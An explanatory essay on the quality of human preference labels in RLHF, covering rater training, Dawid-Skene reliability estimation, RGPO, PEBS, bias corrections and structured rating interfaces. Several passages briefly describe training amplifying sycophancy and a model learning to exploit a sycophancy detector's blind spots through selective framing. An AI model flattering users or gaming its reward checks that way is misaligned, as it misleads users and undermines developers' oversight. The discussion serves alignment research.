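A van moves around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the drive. Participants learned these rules by driving the van, then compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long. The algorithm had to infer the point values from people's choices.

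To do that, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose, which the researchers call a preference model. They compared three:

- **Partial return** adds up the points collected along the path. This is the usual assumption in RLHF.
- **Regret** measures how many points the van's decisions cost it compared with the best possible driving.
- **Change in expected return** adds the points collected to the best score the van can expect from where it ends up, then subtracts the best score it could have expected at the start.

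Suppose one path drives three moves straight towards the destination on ordinary road and scores −3. Another drives three moves directly away from it, picks up a coin on the last move, and scores −2. Partial return favours the second path by 1 point. But the second path leaves the van six moves further from the destination than the first, so its best possible final score is 5 points lower, and regret favours the first path. The third model gives the same ranking as regret unless chance is involved. For example, buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

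The researchers tried three ways to get people's choices to match a chosen model. They displayed the relevant figures beside each path, trained people to calculate and apply them, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and for regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making". The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended model.

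| Intervention | Intended model | Control group | After intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the figures | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
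| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Changing the question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Changing the question, game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Displaying the figures worked for both models, but a developer can't normally do this because the point values are what the algorithm is meant to learn. Training, which included worked examples and two rounds of practice with feedback, also worked for both models in the original game. But the trained groups also got a different question during the real task, such as which path had the highest "score so far", so the result combines the effects of training and wording.

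In the new game, people steered a spaceship towards Earth, and the point values were different. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because people trained in regret found it harder to focus and felt less able to calculate it. But on average, they rated their difficulty focusing at only 2.4 out of 7. The control group already matched regret 73% of the time, which also left less room for improvement.

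Changing the question had a clear effect only for partial return. In the game with chance, where some tunnels sent the van to a random exit, neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction. The question meant to encourage change in expected return instead moved people towards regret on one statistical measure.

Most of these experiments were small, with only nine or ten people per group after filtering, although the first had about 40. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty because they treated each choice as a separate observation, even though each person made about 50. The researchers also removed people who failed comprehension checks after the task. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in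 more than their training.

Better agreement with the intended model did not always help the algorithm. It learned near-optimal driving more often from the choices of people trained in regret than from those of the control group. Training people in partial return made the results worse in the original game, even though their choices matched that model much more closely. The researchers attribute this partly to which pairs of paths people compared. If the algorithm adds the same amount to the value of every move, the totals for two three-move paths rise equally, so comparing them can't reveal the mistake. But if every move seems to earn points, the best plan is to keep driving and never arrive. Adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early improved the results.

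For chatbots, the study is mainly evidence that rater training and wording can change labels. Most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single decision, which largely removes the differences between these preference models. Those differences would matter more for an AI agent that takes many steps, because a rater has to decide whether to judge the result so far or the quality of the agent's decisions.

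### Does training narrow the range of opinion?

The main objection to selecting and training raters is that they may just learn to reproduce the developer's view. The driving study partly supports this. After training in the original game, people taught partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, while people taught regret rated theirs at 6.3. Both groups followed their rule about equally often. In the spaceship game, people followed partial return on 86% of choices despite rating their agreement at only 4.8. Training can therefore get people to record judgments they don't fully share.

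On a question of values, training that changes raters' opinions can look like an improvement in quality. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, so two raters chosen at random agree 58% of the time. If training persuades half of the minority to choose A, agreement rises to nearly 75%, although nobody has corrected a mistake. The difference in reward between the answers doubles, from about 0.85 to 1.73, and the trained model will give answer B less often.

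Selection can have the same effect. One InstructGPT screening test measured whether candidates agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive, a category that included political and judgmental content. Removing inconsistent raters can also shift opinion, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency in their data systematically leaned in one direction. Coyne contrasts InstructGPT with Anthropic's early work, where researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that diverse data would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, but this hope is not evidence from a direct comparison of the two approaches.

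Many tasks have an answer that does not depend on the developer, which is the best reply to the objection. Teaching raters to check the dates in a summary, for example, removes errors without suppressing anyone's values. This is a good reason to train raters on factual tasks, provided the practice answers come from documents, program tests or careful checking. The argument is less persuasive when the answer key is just the researchers' preference, as it was for much of the OpenAI work. Even where the facts are known, the developer can teach raters a poor way of judging them, as the partial-return group showed.

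A developer can test for narrowing by having the same people answer a mix of factual and value questions before and after training. Successful training would make factual answers more accurate and leave the split on value questions about the same. A control group that answers twice without training would show how much people change their answers anyway.

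## Can rater errors be corrected after the labels are collected?

A developer who has already collected preference labels can't go back and train the raters, but can still give less weight to labels from careless ones. Careless raters are hard to identify because measuring their accuracy seems to require the right answers, which the developer was relying on the raters to provide.

Statisticians first met this problem in medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, describe a later version of the problem, in which developers train diagnostic software on the opinions of radiologists. They often do this because only a biopsy can settle whether a spot on a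 scan is cancer. The radiologists range from leading experts to novices, and if several novices make the same mistake about a scan, they outvote the one expert who reads it correctly.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The Dawid-Skene method gets around the missing answers with a loop:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate how often each rater matches them.
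3. Work out the probability of each label again, giving more weight to raters with better records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose that at step 3 a rater who is right 90% of the time says answer A is better, while two raters who are each right 60% of the time say B. Before the vote, A and B were equally likely to be correct. If A is correct, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The votes are four times as likely if A is correct, so A has an 80% chance of being correct, although a majority vote would pick B.

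The same calculation works as a weighted vote, in which a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). The 90% rater gets 2.20 and each 60% rater gets 0.41, so the 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters but not six.

The loop estimates each rater's reliability from how often the raters agree. If these three raters make independent mistakes, the best one agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while the other two agree with each other on only 52%. The loop takes several rounds to make full use of this difference, and Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure" in their abstract. Measured against the majority vote, the best rater first appears to be right 82% of the time and each of the others 76%, so the two weaker raters still outvote the best one when they agree. In the next round the estimates are 78% and 70%. The best rater's vote outweighs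 the other two combined on the sixth round, and with enough pairs the estimates eventually settle at 90% and 60%.

The full Dawid-Skene method estimates a table of error rates for each rater instead of a single accuracy, so it can capture, for instance, someone who calls too many pairs a tie. In a simulation for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), it recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. Without adversarial raters, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points. But the researchers generated the votes independently from known labels, which guarantees the method's main assumption. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) states this assumption: raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. Raykar and colleagues admit that it is not true in general, since nearly every radiologist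 will spot an advanced cancer.

### Adding reliability to the reward model

A developer can also build reliability into the Bradley-Terry formula. Liu and colleagues describe a version with a parameter β for each rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

With β = 1 this is the ordinary formula. With β = 3 a rater has a 95% chance of picking an answer that is 1 point ahead, instead of 73%, and with β = 0 the rater is guessing. A low β reduces the effect of misclicks. If A is ahead by 5 points and the rater picks B, the loss is about 5 at β = 1 but only 1.31 at β = 0.2, so the label changes the scores less.

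The predictions depend only on the product of β and the score difference, so doubling every β and halving every score leaves them unchanged. The developer therefore has to fix the scale, for instance by setting the average β to 1. Liu and colleagues also point out that one number per rater is crude, because someone may be reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. Newer models let β vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background, but they need more labels from each person.

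*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the Dawid-Skene loop to prepare labels for training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates whether the true label for each pair is A, B or a tie, and drops the ties. It then gives a pair more weight in training if the reliable raters agree about it. At the published formula's default setting, a unanimous pair counts about 1.7 times as much as one on which five equally reliable raters split three to two.

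The researchers used two public datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs judged by 227 raters, some of them experts, and the part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824 pairs. They trained two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and two related algorithms, SimPO and IPO, and compared RGPO with labels from an unweighted vote. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

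RGPO scored higher in 32 of the 36 comparisons. With DPO on MultiPref, it raised the Arena-Hard win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 78.2% to 77.1%. Some of the largest gains came in runs where training had made the model worse. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut the Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO brought it back only to 25.6%.

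RGPO's gains may come more from dropping contested pairs than from identifying good raters. RGPO labelled 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the unweighted vote, so it trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler filter, which removed judgments that raters had marked as unsure or random guesses. It raised the Llama model's Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, a gain about half the size of RGPO's, but it removed only 4% of the judgments. A fairer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO, choosing those with the closest votes.

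The gain also depends on a setting that controls how strongly agreement affects the weights. Across six values of this setting, scores on Arena-Hard improved by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and the default value gave the largest improvement.

HelpSteer2 doesn't include rater identities, so Huang and colleagues used each judgment's position in the record instead, treating all the first judgments as one rater, all the second judgments as another, and so on. They argue that scores differ systematically between positions, but acknowledge that the substitution adds noise. If different people filled the same position on different pairs, its estimated reliability describes a mixture of people. The HelpSteer2 gains are therefore weak evidence that RGPO can find careless individuals. The researchers also had no reference labels for either dataset to check whether the new labels were more accurate.

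Even with real identities, some raters' reliabilities were estimated poorly. On MultiPref, most of the raters with the lowest estimated reliabilities had simply judged few pairs.

### Correcting for how people use a scale

Raters can also differ in how they use numbers. A generous rater might give a decent answer 80 out of 100 and a strict one might give it 55, even if they agree about which answers are better. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for this by fitting a line for each rater:

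predicted rating = slope × reward score + offset

The offset captures how generous the rater is, and the slope captures how far their ratings spread as answers improve. With only a few ratings, these estimates are unreliable, so PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) pulls them towards the average for all raters. The weight on a rater's own estimate is

(variance between raters) / (variance between raters + error variance of that rater's estimate)

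Raj's figures for PRISM imply that PEBS gives a rater's own offset a weight of about 56% after six ratings and 91% after 50. If someone's first six ratings suggest that they are 20 points more generous than average, PEBS corrects for about 11 points. If 50 ratings suggest the same 20-point difference, it corrects for about 18.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting ratings left out of the fit. He measured the error as root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

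| Adjustment | Error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate slope and offset, no pull to the average | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.6% compared with fitting one line for everyone. Adjusting only each person's offset reduced it by 7.5%, and this gain appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward scores. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing that some people give higher ratings, and has little to do with what makes an answer good. The gain fell to 5.9% in a stricter test that held out whole conversations. PEBS needs about five ratings per person, and with around three it did worse than one line for everyone.

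Accuracy at picking the preferred answer stayed at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two answers. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, a slope of 10 and an offset of 50 turn these into ratings of 70 and 60, while a slope of 4 and an offset of 70 give 78 and 74. Only a negative slope could reverse the order, and the one rater who had a negative slope had one too slight to change the measured accuracy. Because the order stays the same, PEBS also can't change which answer best-of-N selection picks for a given rater, and a reward model that ranks flattery above the truth will still do so after this adjustment.

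Raj argues that the adjustment can still help training, because training uses the size of score differences as well as their order. The average Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, though the median change was near zero. He attributes the improvement to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the formula, because an offset shifts both answers' scores by the same amount and cancels when one rater compares them. He also reports a reinforcement learning test in which the uncorrected reward collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not.

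PEBS did much worse with some reward models. Raj tested this on HelpSteer2, treating its five scoring categories, such as helpfulness and coherence, as if they were five raters. When he trained the reward model on coherence scores, PEBS raised the error in predicting coherence by 171% with Llama-3-8B as the base model and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The error also rose by about 60% with each of two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. It fell by 42% with Phi-3-medium, and the result for Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. The models for which the adjustment failed gave nearly the same score to many answers, which makes it hard to fit a slope, but Raj does not claim that this caused the failures. Because the "raters" were scoring categories, the failures are more a warning about the choice of reward model than evidence about people. On real raters'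 scores in PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models he tried.

### Subtracting a known bias

If a developer knows what the bias is, they can correct the reward for it directly. Shapira and colleagues, whose account of how training amplifies sycophancy appeared earlier, propose subtracting a penalty from answers that endorse a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

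Here A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. The aim is to stop training from making the model more sycophantic while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. Shapira and colleagues prove that the best penalty for each prompt is

λ = τ × ln(w₁ / w₀)

or zero if this is negative. As before, w₁ and w₀ are the average training weights of agreeing and correcting answers, and a smaller τ means stronger optimisation.

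If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points more than every correction, the penalty needed is 0.5 at any τ. When scores vary, the penalty can depend on τ. Suppose all corrections score 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 2. At τ = 1 no penalty is needed, because the corrections carry slightly more weight. The penalty needed rises to 0.43 at τ = 0.5 and 1.27 at τ = 0.1, because stronger optimisation puts more weight on the few agreeing answers with very high scores. A penalty that works under weak optimisation may therefore be too small in a stronger training run.

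This correction does not remove the sycophancy the model had before training. In the earlier example, where training raised the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 54%, the penalty would only bring it back to 30%. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one value for all prompts that contain a false belief. A single value keeps average sycophancy steady across these prompts, but it can still rise on some and fall on others.

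The developer also needs a way to detect agreement, which could be an AI judge or a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Papadatos and Freedman tested the second approach with best-of-N selection in 2024. Any detector makes mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them during training. For example, it might learn to support a false belief through selective framing that the detector scores as neutral. The developer must also know which users are wrong, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. The correction therefore depends on factual information that the preference labels do not contain.

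Length bias looks easier to correct because a computer can count words. One approach estimates how much an extra hundred words raises the reward and subtracts that amount. SimPO instead scores an answer by its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) rather than the total, so that length alone does not determine the score.

AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length when it compares finished models. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were no longer than its opponent's. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, ordinary DPO training on MultiPref raised the Llama model's raw win rate by 7.9 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 5.3, about a third less.

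Longer answers are sometimes better, however. Suppose each extra hundred words adds 0.3 to the reward, of which 0.1 reflects useful detail and 0.2 reflects padding that impresses raters. Subtracting the full 0.3 would train the model to leave out useful detail. A developer can't separate the two parts using the preference labels alone. To estimate the effect of padding, the developer could have people compare answers with the same content, one of them padded, and assume that the padding adds no value.

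### What labels alone cannot reveal

If two raters agree on 82% of pairs, each could be right 90% of the time or, as in the earlier table, only 10% of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states more generally that, when labels have two options, swapping the true labels and exchanging each rater's error rates to match leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a similar result for more than two categories. Under suitable conditions, the Dawid-Skene method can recover the error rates, but not which category is which.

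Researchers usually settle this by assuming that raters are right more often than wrong. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explicitly requires labels to be "biased toward the truth". Starting the loop from a majority vote has much the same effect in practice. The assumption is reasonable for most pairs but fails on those that mislead most raters.

It is also not enough when raters make the same mistakes. Take the earlier example of one rater who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time, but suppose the two weaker raters always choose the longer answer, which is better in 60% of pairs. They are as accurate as before, but they now agree on every pair. The loop estimates their reliability at 100% and the best rater's at 58%. It therefore ranks the best rater last, although it identified that rater correctly when the mistakes were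 independent. If all three always chose the longer answer, there would be no disagreements to investigate.

A small number of reference labels can correct for such a bias. Suppose each pair in a dataset has one confident and one cautious answer. Careful checks on a sample show that raters choose the confident answer 90% of the time when it is more accurate and 40% of the time when it is less accurate. Across the whole dataset, they choose it 60% of the time. If m is the share of pairs in which the confident answer really is more accurate, then

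0.6 = 0.4 + (0.9 − 0.4) × m

so m is 0.4. Raters chose the confident answer in most pairs, but the cautious one was more accurate in most pairs. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* points out that this type of correction works even if raters' mistakes are not independent. It corrects the overall rate and does not by itself identify which labels are wrong. It can also fail if the error rates vary between kinds of prompt, for instance if confident wording misleads raters more on medical questions than on cooking questions.

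### Is an unusual rater careless or in a minority?

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, one assumption built into RLHF is that pooling recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Methods that estimate reliability usually make the same assumption. As *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) notes, Dawid-Skene and its successors assume that each item has one true label. This is appropriate when raters judge whether a date is correct, but not when they judge whether an answer should be playful or formal.

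Suppose 70 raters always prefer brief answers and 30 always prefer detailed ones. A Dawid-Skene loop that starts from the majority vote gives the 70 a reliability of 100% and the 30 a reliability of 0%. A reliability below 50% produces a negative weight, so the loop counts a vote from one of the 30 as evidence for the opposite answer. In a plain majority vote, the 30 would still have been outvoted on these pairs, but their votes would have counted for the answers they chose.

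In practice, people with different tastes still agree about many pairs. If the two groups agree on 80% of them, each of the 30 raters gets a reliability of about 80%, the same as someone who shares the majority's taste but makes random mistakes on one pair in five. The β parameter has the same problem, because it treats a consistent difference in taste as noise around one shared reward.

Besides having raters judge the same pairs again, a developer can check which pairs the raters disagree on. Random mistakes are scattered across pairs, while members of a minority tend to disagree with the majority on the same ones. A shared misunderstanding can produce the same pattern, so it is worth asking some of the raters for their reasons before changing the weights.

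Dropping contested pairs, as RGPO does, can be fairer to a minority than a majority vote because it does not train the model to follow the majority's view. But it leaves the model closer to its starting behaviour on those questions, and that behaviour may already favour one side. Huang and colleagues say their estimated true preference is not meant to force a single objectively correct answer, but it settles some disputes in favour of raters with higher reliability scores, and those scores depend partly on agreement with other raters.

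PEBS keeps more of the differences between people, but only differences in how they use the scale. It reduced prediction error for 72% of PRISM raters and increased it for 28%. It pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, so a group that contributed little data will look more like everyone else than it is. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters separately when unusual ratings matter for a decision.

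Liu and colleagues argue that developers need to decide what they want to estimate before choosing a model. It could be an average preference, the preference of a particular group, or a separate preference for each person. If the aim is factual accuracy, a developer can estimate each rater's reliability from pairs with reference labels and use it to weight their votes on similar factual questions. The same weights should not be applied to questions of taste, because a rater who does badly on those pairs may still know whether they prefer a short answer.

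## Do more structured questions produce better labels?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and what she won it for. Answer A is "Without question, Marie Curie, who won the 1903 prize in chemistry for discovering polonium and radium. She remains the only person to win Nobel Prizes in two sciences." Answer B is "Marie Curie. She shared the 1903 physics prize for research on radioactivity." Answer A sounds more authoritative and tells the user more, but it names the wrong prize, since Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911.

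Developers can ask a rater about this pair in several ways:

| Protocol | What the rater does | A possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | Picks the better answer | Chooses A because it has more detail |
| Separate scores | Scores each answer from 0 to 4 on several qualities | A gets 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, B gets 3 and 4 |
| One rule at a time | Says whether each answer breaks a rule against false statements | A breaks it, B does not |
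| Marking passages | Highlights anything wrong, irrelevant or missing | Highlights "in chemistry" |
| Written reason | Picks an answer and explains the choice | "A is more informative" or "A has the wrong prize" |

Raters still have to know or look up which prize Curie won in 1903 under every protocol. More structure can only make them more likely to notice the claim and check it, or help them keep their verdict on the facts separate from their general impression, and it may not do even that. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues described earlier, crowd raters were looking specifically for errors and still missed more of them in assertive answers.

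Lambert calls the design of rating interfaces more of an art than a science, because researchers have not thoroughly studied the effects of small changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that changing the wording alone could shift people's choices in a driving game, but this doesn't show whether the same is true when people judge long written answers.

### Splitting answers into single claims

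*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface that breaks each answer into short claims. GPT-4 might split answer A into claims such as "Marie Curie won the 1903 prize in chemistry" and "Marie Curie discovered polonium". Another model estimates how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the interface shows the less relevant ones in paler text. It also links similar claims in the two answers and labels the link with a keyword. With the Curie pair, a rater would probably see a line joining "chemistry" on one side to "physics" on the other, which is a good reason to look up the prize. The full answers stay on the screen.

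Shi and colleagues first simulated raters with a language model. They used a parameter like the β described in the last section to vary how reliably these raters chose the answer they had scored higher. Combining splitting, ranking and linking gave the most accurate choices at every level of reliability.

They then recruited 160 people through Prolific. Each person made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Their choices matched the reference labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. Each comparison took about 18 seconds longer with DxHF, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

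DxHF helped most when people were unsure. Among the 138 participants who did not report complete certainty, the improvement was 6.4 points. If this figure and the overall improvement are both plain averages over participants, the other 22 did about 6 points worse with DxHF. That difference is only about seven answers, so it may be due to chance.

The reference labels were choices that earlier raters had made in Anthropic's helpfulness data, so the experiment shows closer agreement with those raters but can't show whether people caught more factual errors. It also used only ten pairs of answers. Shi and colleagues had removed pairs that required specialist knowledge and pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 30 words. The length filter was a sensible way to keep length from influencing the results, but it means we don't know whether DxHF makes people less likely to choose the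 longer answer.

A smaller test with 36 people removed one feature at a time. The percentages correspond to 72 matching choices out of 108 with the full interface, 71 without the links and 68 without the relevance shading. Participants rated the full version the most useful, but the differences in accuracy are too small to tell which feature matters.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could introduce its own bias through the points it highlights. If the relevance model treated the name of Curie's prize as a minor detail, raters would see the crucial claim in pale grey. They also say the design does not suit judgments of tone, style or coherence, which depend on reading the text as a whole. One participant warned of the same problem.

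### Do raters agree more on narrow questions?

The best early evidence comes from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. The researchers wrote 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. A rater saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several answers.

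To find out whether specific rules helped, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations and had raters judge them against both the specific harm rules and one general rule not to say anything harmful. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.53 for whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 for whether it broke the general one.

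This is a clear gain in agreement on the same conversations. Some of it probably comes from raters being more attentive, but some comes from the researchers deciding in advance what counts as harm. Two raters with different ideas of harm can still agree that a chatbot gave financial advice.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked raters for more detail. The raters read a model's answers to factual questions alongside source passages and marked three kinds of error: first irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, then false or unsupported facts in what remained, and finally information in the passages that the answer had left out.

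Wu and colleagues had two raters mark errors in each of 300 answers. The raters often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed on 83% of the parts of sentences when judging relevance, 92% of sentences when judging facts, and 85% of answers when judging completeness. Wu and colleagues report that this was better than agreement on overall choices. Raw percentages can overstate reliability, though, because some agreement happens by chance. Raters called about 75% of the answers incomplete, and two people choosing "incomplete" at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. The raters also had a human-written answer to compare against, which raters of a new chatbot's answers usually lack.

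Marking errors in one answer took about six minutes, the same time as comparing four answers with each other. For the same money, a developer could therefore buy detailed error labels for one answer or six related preference labels, one for each pair of answers. Wu and colleagues describe the costs as equal, but the better purchase depends on how much each kind of label improves the trained model.

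Scoring answers separately does less to improve agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students use two formats to judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. In one format, the students scored each answer from 1 to 5. At a different time, they used the other format to choose the better answer or neither, and to say how large the difference was. Two students judged each pair, and the instructions deliberately did not define "quality".

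Agreement was similar for scoring and choosing. Weighted kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the choices when their strength was included. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the scores into simple choices, the figures were 0.38 for scoring and 0.40 for choosing directly.

The labels changed more than these averages suggest. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own scores on 60% of pairs, and two different students choosing directly matched each other on 59%. Changing the format therefore changed labels about as often as changing the person did. Kappa, which also accounts for the size of the difference, was somewhat higher, though, for one person across formats (0.50) than for two people using the same format.

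The pairs that caused strong disagreement also differed between formats, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude from this that disagreement depends mainly on the format and the choice of raters, and that very few pairs are ambiguous for everyone. That conclusion seems too strong to me, because nobody judged the same pairs twice in the same format.

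Raters' ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the mismatch, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that scores changed a lot even when the same person rated the same exchange twice. A third session repeating one of the formats would have shown how much of the mismatch came from inconsistency and how much from the change in format.

Asking in both formats did not settle the disputes either. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled all four labels for each pair, overall agreement barely changed. They also labelled the pairs with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, based on how predictable the two answers were to each model. Most of the models they compared agreed strongly with each other but only moderately with people, and the models disagreed about different pairs than people did. High agreement among these small models was therefore a poor predictor of what people would choose.

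The highest agreement figures come from the chipmaker NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, but much of that agreement is due to filtering. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five raters judge each pair in HelpSteer2, one of the datasets in the last section. Raters scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, with no option for a tie, said how much better it was, and gave a reason. Weighted kappa for the raw choices was 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair, then dropped pairs on which even those were far apart and pairs whose average was close to a tie.

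Suppose five raters judge the Curie pair on this scale, where −3 means A is much better and 3 means B is much better. Three raters who like the detail give −2, −2 and −3, while two who looked up the prize give 2 and 3. The filter discards the ratings from the two who checked and records a clear win for A, with nearly perfect agreement among the remaining three.

### Do the labels train better models?

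Wu and colleagues trained one small language model on the marked errors and another on the same group's overall choices. Raters then compared 200 pairs of answers, preferring the first model's answer 61 times and the second's 49 times, with 90 ties. A gap that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. The first model's advantage in completeness was clearer, with 39 wins to 19.

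The model trained on marked errors also made fewer factual and relevance errors, and the model trained on overall choices produced more irrelevant or repetitive text than before this training. But raters counted these errors using the same form that was used to collect the first model's training labels. If the form left out some kind of mistake, the evaluation would miss it too.

Wu and colleagues also report that their reward model for completeness predicted raters' judgments correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall choices. Each model was predicting its own kind of label, so the result shows that judgments of completeness are easier to predict. That is useful for training, but it doesn't show which labels are more correct.

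For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues compared a classifier that learned each rule separately with one that learned only whether a conversation broke any rule. They trained both on 70% of the same 538 conversations and tested them on the rest. The test again measured agreement with raters, this time by how often each classifier ranked a conversation that raters said broke a rule above one they said did not. The classifier with separate rules scored 0.85 and the one with a single label scored 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. With half the training data, the classifier with separate rules still scored 0.81, so the more detailed labels helped it learn more from each conversation.

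Training Sparrow on overall choices alone made people prefer its answers but also made it break rules more often. Adding a reward for following the rules reduced violations. When people tried to make the finished chatbot break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. It still did badly on several rules, including those against stereotypes and medical advice, for which the researchers had collected less data.

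NVIDIA researchers Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later used a shorter form in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asking raters only for an overall choice and a reason of one or two sentences. They chose raters more carefully, requiring a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming ones. Raters could search the web but not use language models. Reward models trained on the 40,476 pairs scored about 10 points higher than the previous best on two public tests. But the gain can't be attributed to the form, because the new dataset was also more than four times as large as the old one and covered harder and more varied questions.

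The HelpSteer2 experiments are better controlled because they used the same answers with different labels. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, a model trained on the helpfulness scores alone scored 93.0%. Training on all five scores gave 92.4%, and training on plain choices between two answers gave 91.5%. Counting a "much better" label three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one raised the result for choices to 92.7%. The best model was trained on the helpfulness scores first and then on these weighted choices, and it reached 94.1% after a final adjustment.

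These results suggest that scores and choices carry slightly different information, and that adding four other scores to a helpfulness score helps little. But the differences are small, and NVIDIA's researchers stopped using RewardBench in the HelpSteer3 work, partly because reward models could pick up on formatting clues in its mathematics answers.

### Someone still has to weigh the scores

Separate scores don't settle which Curie answer is better. In the table at the start, A scores 1 point higher on helpfulness and B scores 2 points higher on correctness. If the two scores are combined using weights that add up to 1, A wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is above two thirds.

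The experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how much this decision matters. They trained with

total reward = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × factual accuracy + w₃ × completeness

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Cutting w₁ from 0.4 to 0.2 while leaving the other weights alone made the answers 46% longer. According to the reward models, the share of sentences free of factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of text free of irrelevance and repetition fell from 64% to 43%. The raters' labels were the same throughout.

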